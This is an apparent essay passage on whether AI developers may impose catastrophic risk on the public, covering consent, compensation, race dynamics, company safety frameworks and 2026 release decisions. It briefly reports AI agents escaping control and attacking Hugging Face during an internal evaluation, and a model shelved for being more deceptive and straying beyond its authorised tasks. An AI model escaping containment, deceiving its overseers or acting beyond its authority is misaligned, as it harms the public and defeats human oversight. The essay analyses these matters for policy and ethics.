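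### Who gains and who bears the risk

Bostrom finds that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not survive until a later launch, so if everyone considers only their own interests, they should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, waiting a year lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. A person benefits only if they are alive at the launch and it succeeds. The table shows the chance of both for three people, with illustrative death rates for the second and third.

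| Person | Chance of dying of other causes within a year | Chance of benefiting if the launch is now | Chance of benefiting if it is a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 80% | 81.9% |
| Person in her seventies | 2.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Gravely ill patient | 50% | 80% | 41% |

Anyone whose risk of dying within the year is below about 2.4% is better off waiting. Since only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, no more than a third of people can face a risk of 2.4% or higher, and the true share is probably much smaller. If everyone voted for their own survival, a majority would vote to wait, and the ill patient's chance of benefiting would fall by nearly half.

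She would have a serious complaint. But if the world waited, her illness would kill her, whereas a failed launch would kill people who could otherwise have lived for decades. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, as many theories of social policy do, favours an earlier launch. This is a good argument only if the benefits reach them. In his model, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% for treatments that add 20 years. If the treatments have only an even chance of reaching her, the limit falls to 20%, and if they will never reach her, it falls to zero. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he sets both issues aside in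 his paper. Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor needs to address them.

An early launch also looks less fair to the young if everyone should get about seventy years of life before anyone gets more. A failed launch would take those years from a child, while an eighty-year-old has already had them. Bostrom rejects this view of fairness and suspects it appeals to people mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might be able to prevent.

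Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between the people who decide about an AI system's risks, those who benefit and those who are exposed. With a self-driving taxi, for example, the company decides, the passenger benefits and a pedestrian may get hurt. People who are affected but have no say depend on those who decide, and Douglas and colleagues warn that this dependence can become domination. They argue that decision-makers prevent this by meeting their responsibilities to the people they affect.

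That may not be enough. Republican political theory is concerned with freedom from domination, or arbitrary power. Many of its defenders hold that a person is not free if her safety depends on someone else's goodwill, even if she is treated well. On this view, a conscientious chief executive could still dominate the farmer.

AI executives would die in a human extinction too, but Häggström's taxi driver would also die in the crash, and he still had to ask his passengers. An executive with shares worth billions and a chance at a place in history may reasonably accept a higher risk than the farmer would.

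### Paying people for the risk

A developer might offer to compensate the people it endangers. Richard Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people are in the same position, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane, so about ten will be hit. Jeb is hit and loses an arm, and $500,000 would make up for the loss.

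Those who benefit from air travel could pay each victim $500,000 after the accident, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance. Either scheme would cost about $5 million and give each person the same expected payment. Someone who looks only at people's prospects before the accident has no reason to prefer paying the victims, and would have to prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he had lost his arm, that the dollar he had already received was his compensation.

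Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. Endörfer asks how much help this duty requires. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it covers the full $500,000, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of permitting more ordinary activities.

Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view, on which a risky practice can be acceptable if its victims receive enough compensation to leave them no worse off. Compensation does not excuse everything. For example, nobody may play Russian roulette with a stranger's legs and then pay for the damage. Compensation also cannot make up for a death, so if a practice is almost certain to kill someone, Endörfer would generally permit it only if it saved more people from comparable harm, as when speeding ambulances kill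 one person but save two.

Since extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, a developer could pay for that risk only in advance. Jones values a year of life in the United States at six years of consumption. At that rate, fair payment for a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life would be 0.01 × 40 × 6, or 2.4 years of consumption per person. If the same rate held everywhere, paying everyone would take 2.4 years of the world's consumption. For a one in a million risk, each person would be owed only about two hours of consumption, which a very rich company might be able to afford. But paying people would not mean that they had agreed to the risk.

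A promise to pay afterwards would be worth little even if most people survived. If a catastrophe killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the AI developer would owe $10 trillion, far more than it could be expected to pay. Better medicine would not compensate the victims either, because it would arrive only if the launch succeeded.

### Children and future generations

More than two billion of the people at risk are children. Parents can consent to some things on their behalf, but only in the child's interest. A mother may accept a vaccine's risks to protect her son, but she may not risk his life to get a cure for her own disease. In Bostrom's scenario, nearly all children would do better to wait, so a parent who voted for an immediate launch to save herself would be voting against her child's interest.

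Nobody can ask future generations for their consent. Wong notes that if consent must be explicit, geoengineering would require the impossible, because it will affect people who do not yet exist. People sometimes appeal to presumed consent instead. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, considers such appeals confused and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that later generations would inherit. Bioethicists mostly base the need for consent on respect for individual autonomy, and a person who does not exist has no decisions to respect.

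Even if Gunderson is right, the living may have other duties to people who come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that buries nuclear waste to live slightly better for a century. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Under a safer policy, different couples would have met and had different children, and the victims would never have existed. Their short lives are still worth living, so it is hard to say how the policy made them worse off.

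Contractualists can answer that people owe a justification to whoever will live later, even without knowing who that will be. A reckless driver wrongs the people on the street even if he doesn't know who they are. Parfit's community knows that people will live near the waste and will not want to die at 40, and a slightly higher standard of living is a poor reason to endanger them. The victims could be glad to exist and still blame those who chose the policy.

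This argument covers AI catastrophes that leave survivors. People born into permanent servitude under a small group that controlled a superintelligence could blame those who took the risk. The argument does not cover extinction, because nobody would be born afterwards to have a complaint. An objection to extinction on behalf of later generations needs another basis, such as the value of humanity's survival.

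Future people can also be counted as beneficiaries if AI allows many more happy people to exist. Knutsson gives the creation of a happy person as a possible example of a pure benefit, since someone who is never born does not suffer from missing out. If it is one, creating happy people is an especially weak reason to endanger living people who have not agreed to the risk. Anyone who thinks it matters greatly how many happy people ever live would disagree.

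### What the public accepts

The world has never voted on powerful AI, but polls give some idea of what people think. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled American adults in 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that protecting American workers had about as much support as human control.

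These answers are strong evidence against implied consent in the United States. Most people tell pollsters that the current pace of AI development is too fast, so a developer can hardly claim that the public has accepted it by keeping quiet. But the answers do not show how large a risk of extinction people would accept. One man told the reporters that his main worry was losing his trucking job to self-driving trucks. Someone who thinks the pace is about right may believe that AI poses no danger, so her answer does not mean that she would accept a 1% chance of extinction.

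A better poll could state the probability of catastrophe and the benefit, and ask people whether they would take the risk. The answers would still depend on which alternatives the pollster mentioned and on whether people believed the figures. Even a large majority in favour would not amount to consent, because respondents have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else. If a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon may not go ahead just because 64% of other patients say they would have agreed to it. A poll can help show whether a government's policy has public support, but it cannot justify imposing the risk on someone who objects.

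The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike Saunders's standard, the statement requires public support even if scientists agree that the system is safe.

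The statement does not define "strong" or say which public has to agree. If American support were enough to lift the ban, about 96% of the people exposed to the risk would have had no say.

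## Does it matter that someone else would take the risk anyway?

A developer with neither proof of safety nor the consent of the people at risk can still argue that refusing to build a dangerous system would protect nobody, because a competitor would build one instead. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

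The modest form of the argument is that one more developer adds little to the danger. The bolder form is that a careful developer reduces the danger by replacing a reckless one or setting an example that others follow.

### Added risk and total risk

The risk that one developer adds is the total risk from all developers if that developer goes ahead, minus the total if it stops.

Suppose five developers together create a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If any one of them stopped, the other four would hire its engineers and take over its customers, so the risk would fall only to 9.8%. Each developer therefore adds 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the five projects together produce benefits worth 400 million lives, and that the world would lose benefits worth 20 million lives if one developer stopped.

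| What a developer compares | Benefit, in lives | Expected deaths | Benefit ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds to each side | 20 million | 16 million | 1.25 |
| The totals for all five | 400 million | 800 million | 0.5 |
| The total benefit and its own added risk | 400 million | 16 million | 25 |

A benefit worth 20 million lives is far smaller than 800 million expected deaths, but it looks commensurate with the 16 million that each developer adds. Each developer therefore goes ahead, and together they do twice as much harm as good. The five added risks come to only 80 million expected deaths. Nobody counts the other 720 million, because each developer assumes that the other four will go ahead anyway.

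The comparison in the last row of the table is a mistake. A company that counts every disease AI might cure, but only the danger it adds itself, gets a ratio of 25, which exceeds even the tenfold margin that Saunders first proposed. But if its rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, they would also find most of the cures.

A developer that cannot influence what anyone else does should consider the risk it adds. A government that could stop all five companies, or five companies that could agree to stop together, should consider the total risk. Which measure a developer should use therefore depends largely on how fixed its rivals' plans are.

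### Conditions for joining a race

Saunders defines a race by how people justify their actions. Alice is racing Bob if she does something that would be bad, given its effects on other people, and defends it by saying that it improves her chance of winning and that the world is better off if she wins than if Bob does. She can be racing even if nothing she does makes Bob go faster. Saunders thinks that anyone at a leading Western AI company who would prefer the whole field to move more slowly works for a company in a race.

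He does not rule out racing. His Principles 3 to 6 set out what people should do if they want to rely on this justification.

Principle 3 is to have an exit strategy, with written conditions for stopping and a plan for how to stop. A company might stop once it had a comfortable lead, or once its rival had changed enough that losing no longer seemed so bad. Saunders doesn't think an AI company could realistically stop work entirely, but it could stop making its models more intelligent and work on making them more reliable. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an exit strategy of sorts. The company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Saunders considered this promise mostly unrealistic.

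His example of a race that went on too long is the Manhattan Project. If he had joined it to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was unlikely to build one. By late 1944 American intelligence officers had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, while nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. By then, beating Germany was no longer a reason to take whatever risk of igniting the atmosphere Compton had been willing to accept.

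Saunders suspects that the Allies could have learned the truth about Germany sooner. Under Principle 4, anyone who races must keep accurate intelligence about the rival and avoid racing their "own shadow". This matters in the LessWrong example, where an American project with an 8% risk of AI takeover forestalls a Chinese project with a 50% risk. If p is the chance that the Chinese project would succeed in building its system, stopping the American one leaves a risk of 0.5 × p, which is lower than 8% whenever p is below 16%. Going first must also stop the rival, because if both projects went ahead and their risks were independent, the total risk would be 54%.

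For a race with China, Saunders wants evidence from people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, not rough guesses about how fast China could build them. He also points out that a competitor may be close behind only because it copies the leader. Such a competitor could keep up but not overtake, and might have to slow down if the leader did.

Principle 5 is to weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing. Saunders thinks some Western companies would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how large the difference is or whether it will last. He is afraid that an authoritarian state will get the technology first, but more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners on safety.

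Principle 6 is to seriously attempt alternatives. Diplomacy takes few resources compared with racing, and it is certain to fail if a government assumes it will. The United States could also make it easier for Chinese AI researchers to immigrate, as it built the atomic bomb largely with the help of scientists who had chosen it over Germany. Companies could compete on reliability. Saunders mentions sabotage as a last resort, like the Allied attacks on heavy water production in Norway, but only by a government and only against a party that is behaving recklessly.

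If a developer meets these conditions, outsiders can check its claim that someone else would take the risk anyway. Saunders saw no serious attempt to meet the conditions at OpenAI, apart from one unsuccessful effort at an alternative.

### Sharing the blame

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for his fraction of the whole harm.

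If the five developers divided their 800 million expected deaths this way, each would be responsible for 160 million, ten times the number it adds. But dividing a total can lead to bad choices. Derek Parfit imagined a rescue in which four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners. A fifth who joined them could claim a share of 20 lives, but she would do far more good by saving ten other people whom nobody else could reach.

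Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but this excuses neither of them. By this reasoning, what the five developers do together is wrong. The reasoning gives less guidance to a developer whose rivals refuse to stop, except that the developer should try to persuade them, as Principle 6 also requires.

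In the online debate about AI companies, a critic of Anthropic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. A defender answered that nobody at the company intends to kill anyone and, like Bostrom, compared its work to risky surgery. The critic replied that surgeons need consent.

The defender's example of nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss. Many people who want all countries to disarm do not think one country must disarm alone, even though its weapons add to the danger. But a country's nuclear weapons may deter a rival from using its own, whereas one company's AI does not deter another company's AI from escaping control. The comparison therefore works only if careful developers' systems can defend the world against those of careless developers.

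### When the most optimistic developer decides

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In their example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

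Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each developer able to start it has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If only one developer could start it, the chance that the project goes ahead is 10%. With five developers it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%, if their mistakes are independent. This can happen even if no developer is biased or reckless. The effect resembles the optimizer's curse, except that several developers judge the same plan, instead of one company judging several plans.

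Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to one another and take into account that others with the same information have held back. A developer that is much less worried than most informed people should suspect that it is wrong. The curse can also arise when any one party can block a plan. For example, a joint slowdown by AI companies might fail because the least worried company refused to take part.

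The unilateralist's curse and the argument from added risk can together produce a race that hardly anyone wanted. The most optimistic developer starts, and others who wish it had not started join in because they reason that they would add little to the danger.

### The case for taking part

A developer that lowers the total risk has a much better defence than one that only adds a little to it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this defence of Anthropic. He argues that the odds depend on how developers train their systems and what safeguards they use, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt and show that responsible practices are commercially possible. Its AI may also help defend against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

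Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It works partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that leading its competitors gives a company more influence over them but also speeds up the whole field.

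The outcome depends on whether the newcomer removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the existing developers create a 10% risk of catastrophe. A newcomer adds 0.5 percentage points through its own systems and another 1 point by making everyone hurry. If its research and example remove a fifth of the original risk, the total falls to 9.5%. If they remove only a tenth, it rises to 10.5%.

If the total risk fell, someone who judges by expected value would not object to the newcomer. Ex ante contractualists could probably accept it too, since each person's chance of dying would be lower. But nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. Häggström, responding to the January essay, worried that Amodei was prone to motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. People outside Anthropic would need to review any argument that its existence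 is a net benefit.

They would also have to consider what would happen if the company stopped. The critic in the online debate thought that if a business worth billions shut down for fear of causing extinction, the public and the staff of other AI companies would take the danger far more seriously. This is speculative, as is the assumption that stopping would change nothing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

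Some developers have written the argument into their safety frameworks, the published rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", according to the framework's text as reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

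The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its conditions are better than nothing, but they measure added risk, so in the example of the five developers, each company could decide that its 0.2 percentage points was not a meaningful increase. If several companies had the same clause, one careless developer could lead them all to lower their safeguards to just above its own. OpenAI may yet change the clause, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

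According to Semafor, Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The company dropped that pledge in early 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

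That prediction is plausible if the developer that pauses is the most careful one. It is a good reason not to rely on a company's promise to stop on its own, but a company could still promise to stop if the others did. In the example, the risk falls from 10% to 9.8% if one developer stops, and to zero if five stop together. A clause that lets a company relax when a rival behaves badly does nothing to bring about a joint stop.

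Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Such a promise would count as an exit strategy under Principle 3 only if it specified in advance what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

### An agreement to slow down

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

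On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. But limiting the pace of development would require an agreement among companies, with help from governments, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

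Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By Saunders's definition, all four were in a race. Their statements also weaken the excuse that someone else would take the risk anyway, because none of them can easily claim that the other three are determined to go ahead regardless. Each might still doubt that the others would keep their word, and the statements did not bind developers in China.

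Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

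The companies can argue on moral grounds that an agreement could protect billions of people who are not their customers, but American courts may not accept this argument. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer could therefore find that competition keeps it from slowing down alone and that the law forbids it to slow down with others.

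Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to start work. The waiver looked unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because he feared that the companies would collude. President Donald Trump rejected calls for regulation. At the end of September he hosted technology leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

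These obstacles make slowing down harder, but they do not excuse a company from trying. It can still ask for a law that also binds its competitors, and even the plaintiffs accept that asking for one is legal.

### What employees owe

An engineer at an AI company can make the same argument as her employer, since the company would replace her if she left. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would pursue the work more zealously. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George as no more responsible for what he does than for what he fails to prevent others from doing.

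Saunders lists warning signs for people in this position. They may find that managers withhold important information from them or exclude them from decisions, or that nobody corrects bad decisions. He finds it hard to know what is right in such cases, but considers leaving the safest default. When he resigned from OpenAI, he planned to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it was worth staying. He changed his mind after the company presented him with its non-disparagement agreement. When Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

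An engineer who resigns can no longer object from inside the company. Many or all of the people who joined Saunders in arguing against releasing Critical systems later left OpenAI too, so the next proposal to release one would meet less resistance there. But an engineer who leaves can work for a government or a non-profit, as Saunders planned to do. He argues that if AI companies employ all the experts, nobody else will be able to judge what the companies are doing.

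He asks those who stay to decide in advance how they would respond to a high-risk decision. Someone who stays to influence such decisions should also notice whether she ever influences one, because she can justify staying through almost anything by hoping to have influence later.

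## Do existing rules hold developers to this standard?

No government applies Saunders's standard to AI. The most similar official policy is the United States policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) published a policy on the biological research it funds. Its strictest rules covered experiments that might produce a pathogen with greater potential to cause a pandemic. A department could approve such an experiment only if reviewers found that its "potential benefits to society justify the potential risks", and that no feasible method would answer the same question equally well with less risk. The scientists also had to show that they could work safely and respond quickly to accidents. The reviewers could not report directly to the head of the office funding the research.

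This comes close to Saunders's second principle and adds a condition about safer methods that is not among his four requirements. The policy was weaker than his standard because it required no safety margin, so benefits that exceeded the risks by a tenth might have been enough.

A strict test also does little if few experiments reach the reviewers. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel responsible under an earlier 2017 policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The small number of reviews is more worrying than the high approval rate, which does not prove that the panel was lax, since scientists may not submit proposals they expect to fail. According to Reason, the panel never saw some experiments it should have reviewed, including American-funded experiments on coronaviruses in Wuhan.

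The 2024 policy had little chance to do better. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement that month. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety staff's views of the policy, note how quickly the government withdrew it.

Its successor, issued on July 20, 2026 (United States Government, 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment might fall under the ban, the scientists and their institution must assess its risks and benefits. An independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, then advises the funding agency. This body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their work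 falls outside the rules, which should make it harder for risky experiments to escape review.

ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, uses almost the same words as Saunders. Its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes a ban on research that poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". The full policy is less clear about whether benefits can ever justify a project. It starts from the view that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". This suggests that the government has weighed risks against benefits once for the whole category, and that scientists may not weigh them again. But a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of new medical countermeasures against the possible harm, which seems to reopen the question.

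The policy also states a de minimis threshold in words instead of numbers. An experiment has the "potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they would call technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. Unlike the limits for dams, this threshold does not depend on how many people might die.

Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research already flagged as possibly dangerous stays on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. The ban covers only federal money, and stopping privately funded research of this kind would take a new law. A funding ban gives a government great power over university biologists but much less over AI companies, which raise billions of dollars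 privately.

### What the companies promise

AI developers write most of the rules that bind them. Saunders would ideally cap the risk whatever the benefit, and of these rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* looks most like such a cap. The April 2025 version bars OpenAI from releasing a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The test does not consider benefits, so a model's usefulness does not change the safeguards it needs.

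However, the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. Expected benefits can easily influence this decision without anyone recording them, since an executive who expects a model to do enormous good may find it easier to call the remaining risk small.

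The framework also sets hard thresholds only for dangers that OpenAI can measure. It lists as subjects for research a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. Some of these subjects trigger extra precautions in a model that is dangerous in other ways, but none has a High or Critical level of its own. Leaving out a threshold that nobody can test is sensible, but under Saunders's standard a developer's inability to measure a danger counts against going ahead, whereas here it results in a weaker rule.

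Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works in a similar way. The company defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. Under the September 2025 version, before the company publicly releases a model that reaches one of these levels, it must make a safety case showing that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. It must do the same before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate. Google's general *AI Principles* (2025) do commit the company to AI whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This is close to Saunders's margin, but the framework does not turn it into a test that a model could fail.

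Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to contain a promise to stop development. The version from early 2026 relies more on regular risk reports that describe the dangers of the company's models and its precautions against them. Anthropic would still delay development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is closer to weighing risk than to capping it, because the risk the company will accept depends on what it thinks would happen if it held back. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the main decisions, and outside experts review some of the reports.

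The table compares the three frameworks with Saunders's four requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss risks to outsiders | Yes, for severe harms | Yes, in risk reports | Yes, for listed dangers |
| Assess risks and benefits with similar rigour | No, the tests are of dangers | No, the reports concentrate on dangers | No, the tests are of dangers |
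| Show that benefits exceed risks by a clear margin | No | No | No |
| Submit the case to independent reviewers | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A company with a strict enough cap on risk could ignore the second and third requirements, since it would not be relying on benefits to justify the risk. But none of the three frameworks gives a figure for how much catastrophic risk may remain. The companies therefore neither cap the risk at a stated level nor show that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

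### Release decisions in 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was its first model at the Critical level for hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). When Saunders worked at OpenAI, one of its executives had wanted to keep open the option of releasing such a model. The benefit OpenAI cited was that such models can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

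Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the most advanced features for a small group of testers. The company also designed its new safeguards to stop both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI can therefore argue that it kept the commitment Saunders had fought for, which allowed the release of a Critical system once the company had reduced the risk.

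The timing weakens this argument. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and in August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was a Critical model, and it released Astra two days later. OpenAI thus had to decide what was safe enough while a product was awaiting release, which rules written in advance are supposed to prevent.

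Anthropic faced a similar choice in April over a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It decided not to make the model generally available, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was better at finding them in practice.

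Restricting access can greatly improve the ratio of benefit to risk. Suppose that professional defenders account for 80% of a model's benefit to security and only 5% of the risk of misuse. Giving the model only to them would make the ratio 16 times as high. Restricted access does much less to prevent loss of control, which can happen without any customer's involvement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal security evaluation, which the company was running with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities.

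Project Glasswing is also one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a promised benefit with results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had been fixed. The rest may still be fixed, and a flaw that maintainers know about is better than one that only attackers know about. But a net-benefit case that counted every discovery as a fix would have overstated this benefit more than twentyfold.

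In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on this class of model therefore lasted about two months.

In September OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model would not come out in October as planned because it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Neither account describes anyone at OpenAI asking whether the model's usefulness might make up for its faults. The company treated its alignment standard as a cap and gave up revenue to respect it. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

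This is good evidence that a framework can restrain a company even when a launch date is close. It is weaker evidence about how much risk the company accepts, because failing a test shows only that a model was worse than some standard. If that standard was roughly the behaviour of earlier models, a model could pass and still be dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes precautions at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and the company now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

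Anthropic's announcement in November concerned a danger that begins before any release. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In a filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on an expectation is cautious, and Saunders would want it where waiting for proof could be too late. But to make a net-benefit case, Anthropic would still need to show that faster research does more good than harm.

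### Outside evaluators

In 2026, companies made the most progress on Saunders's last requirement, independent review. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

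OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as organisations whose staff will work inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

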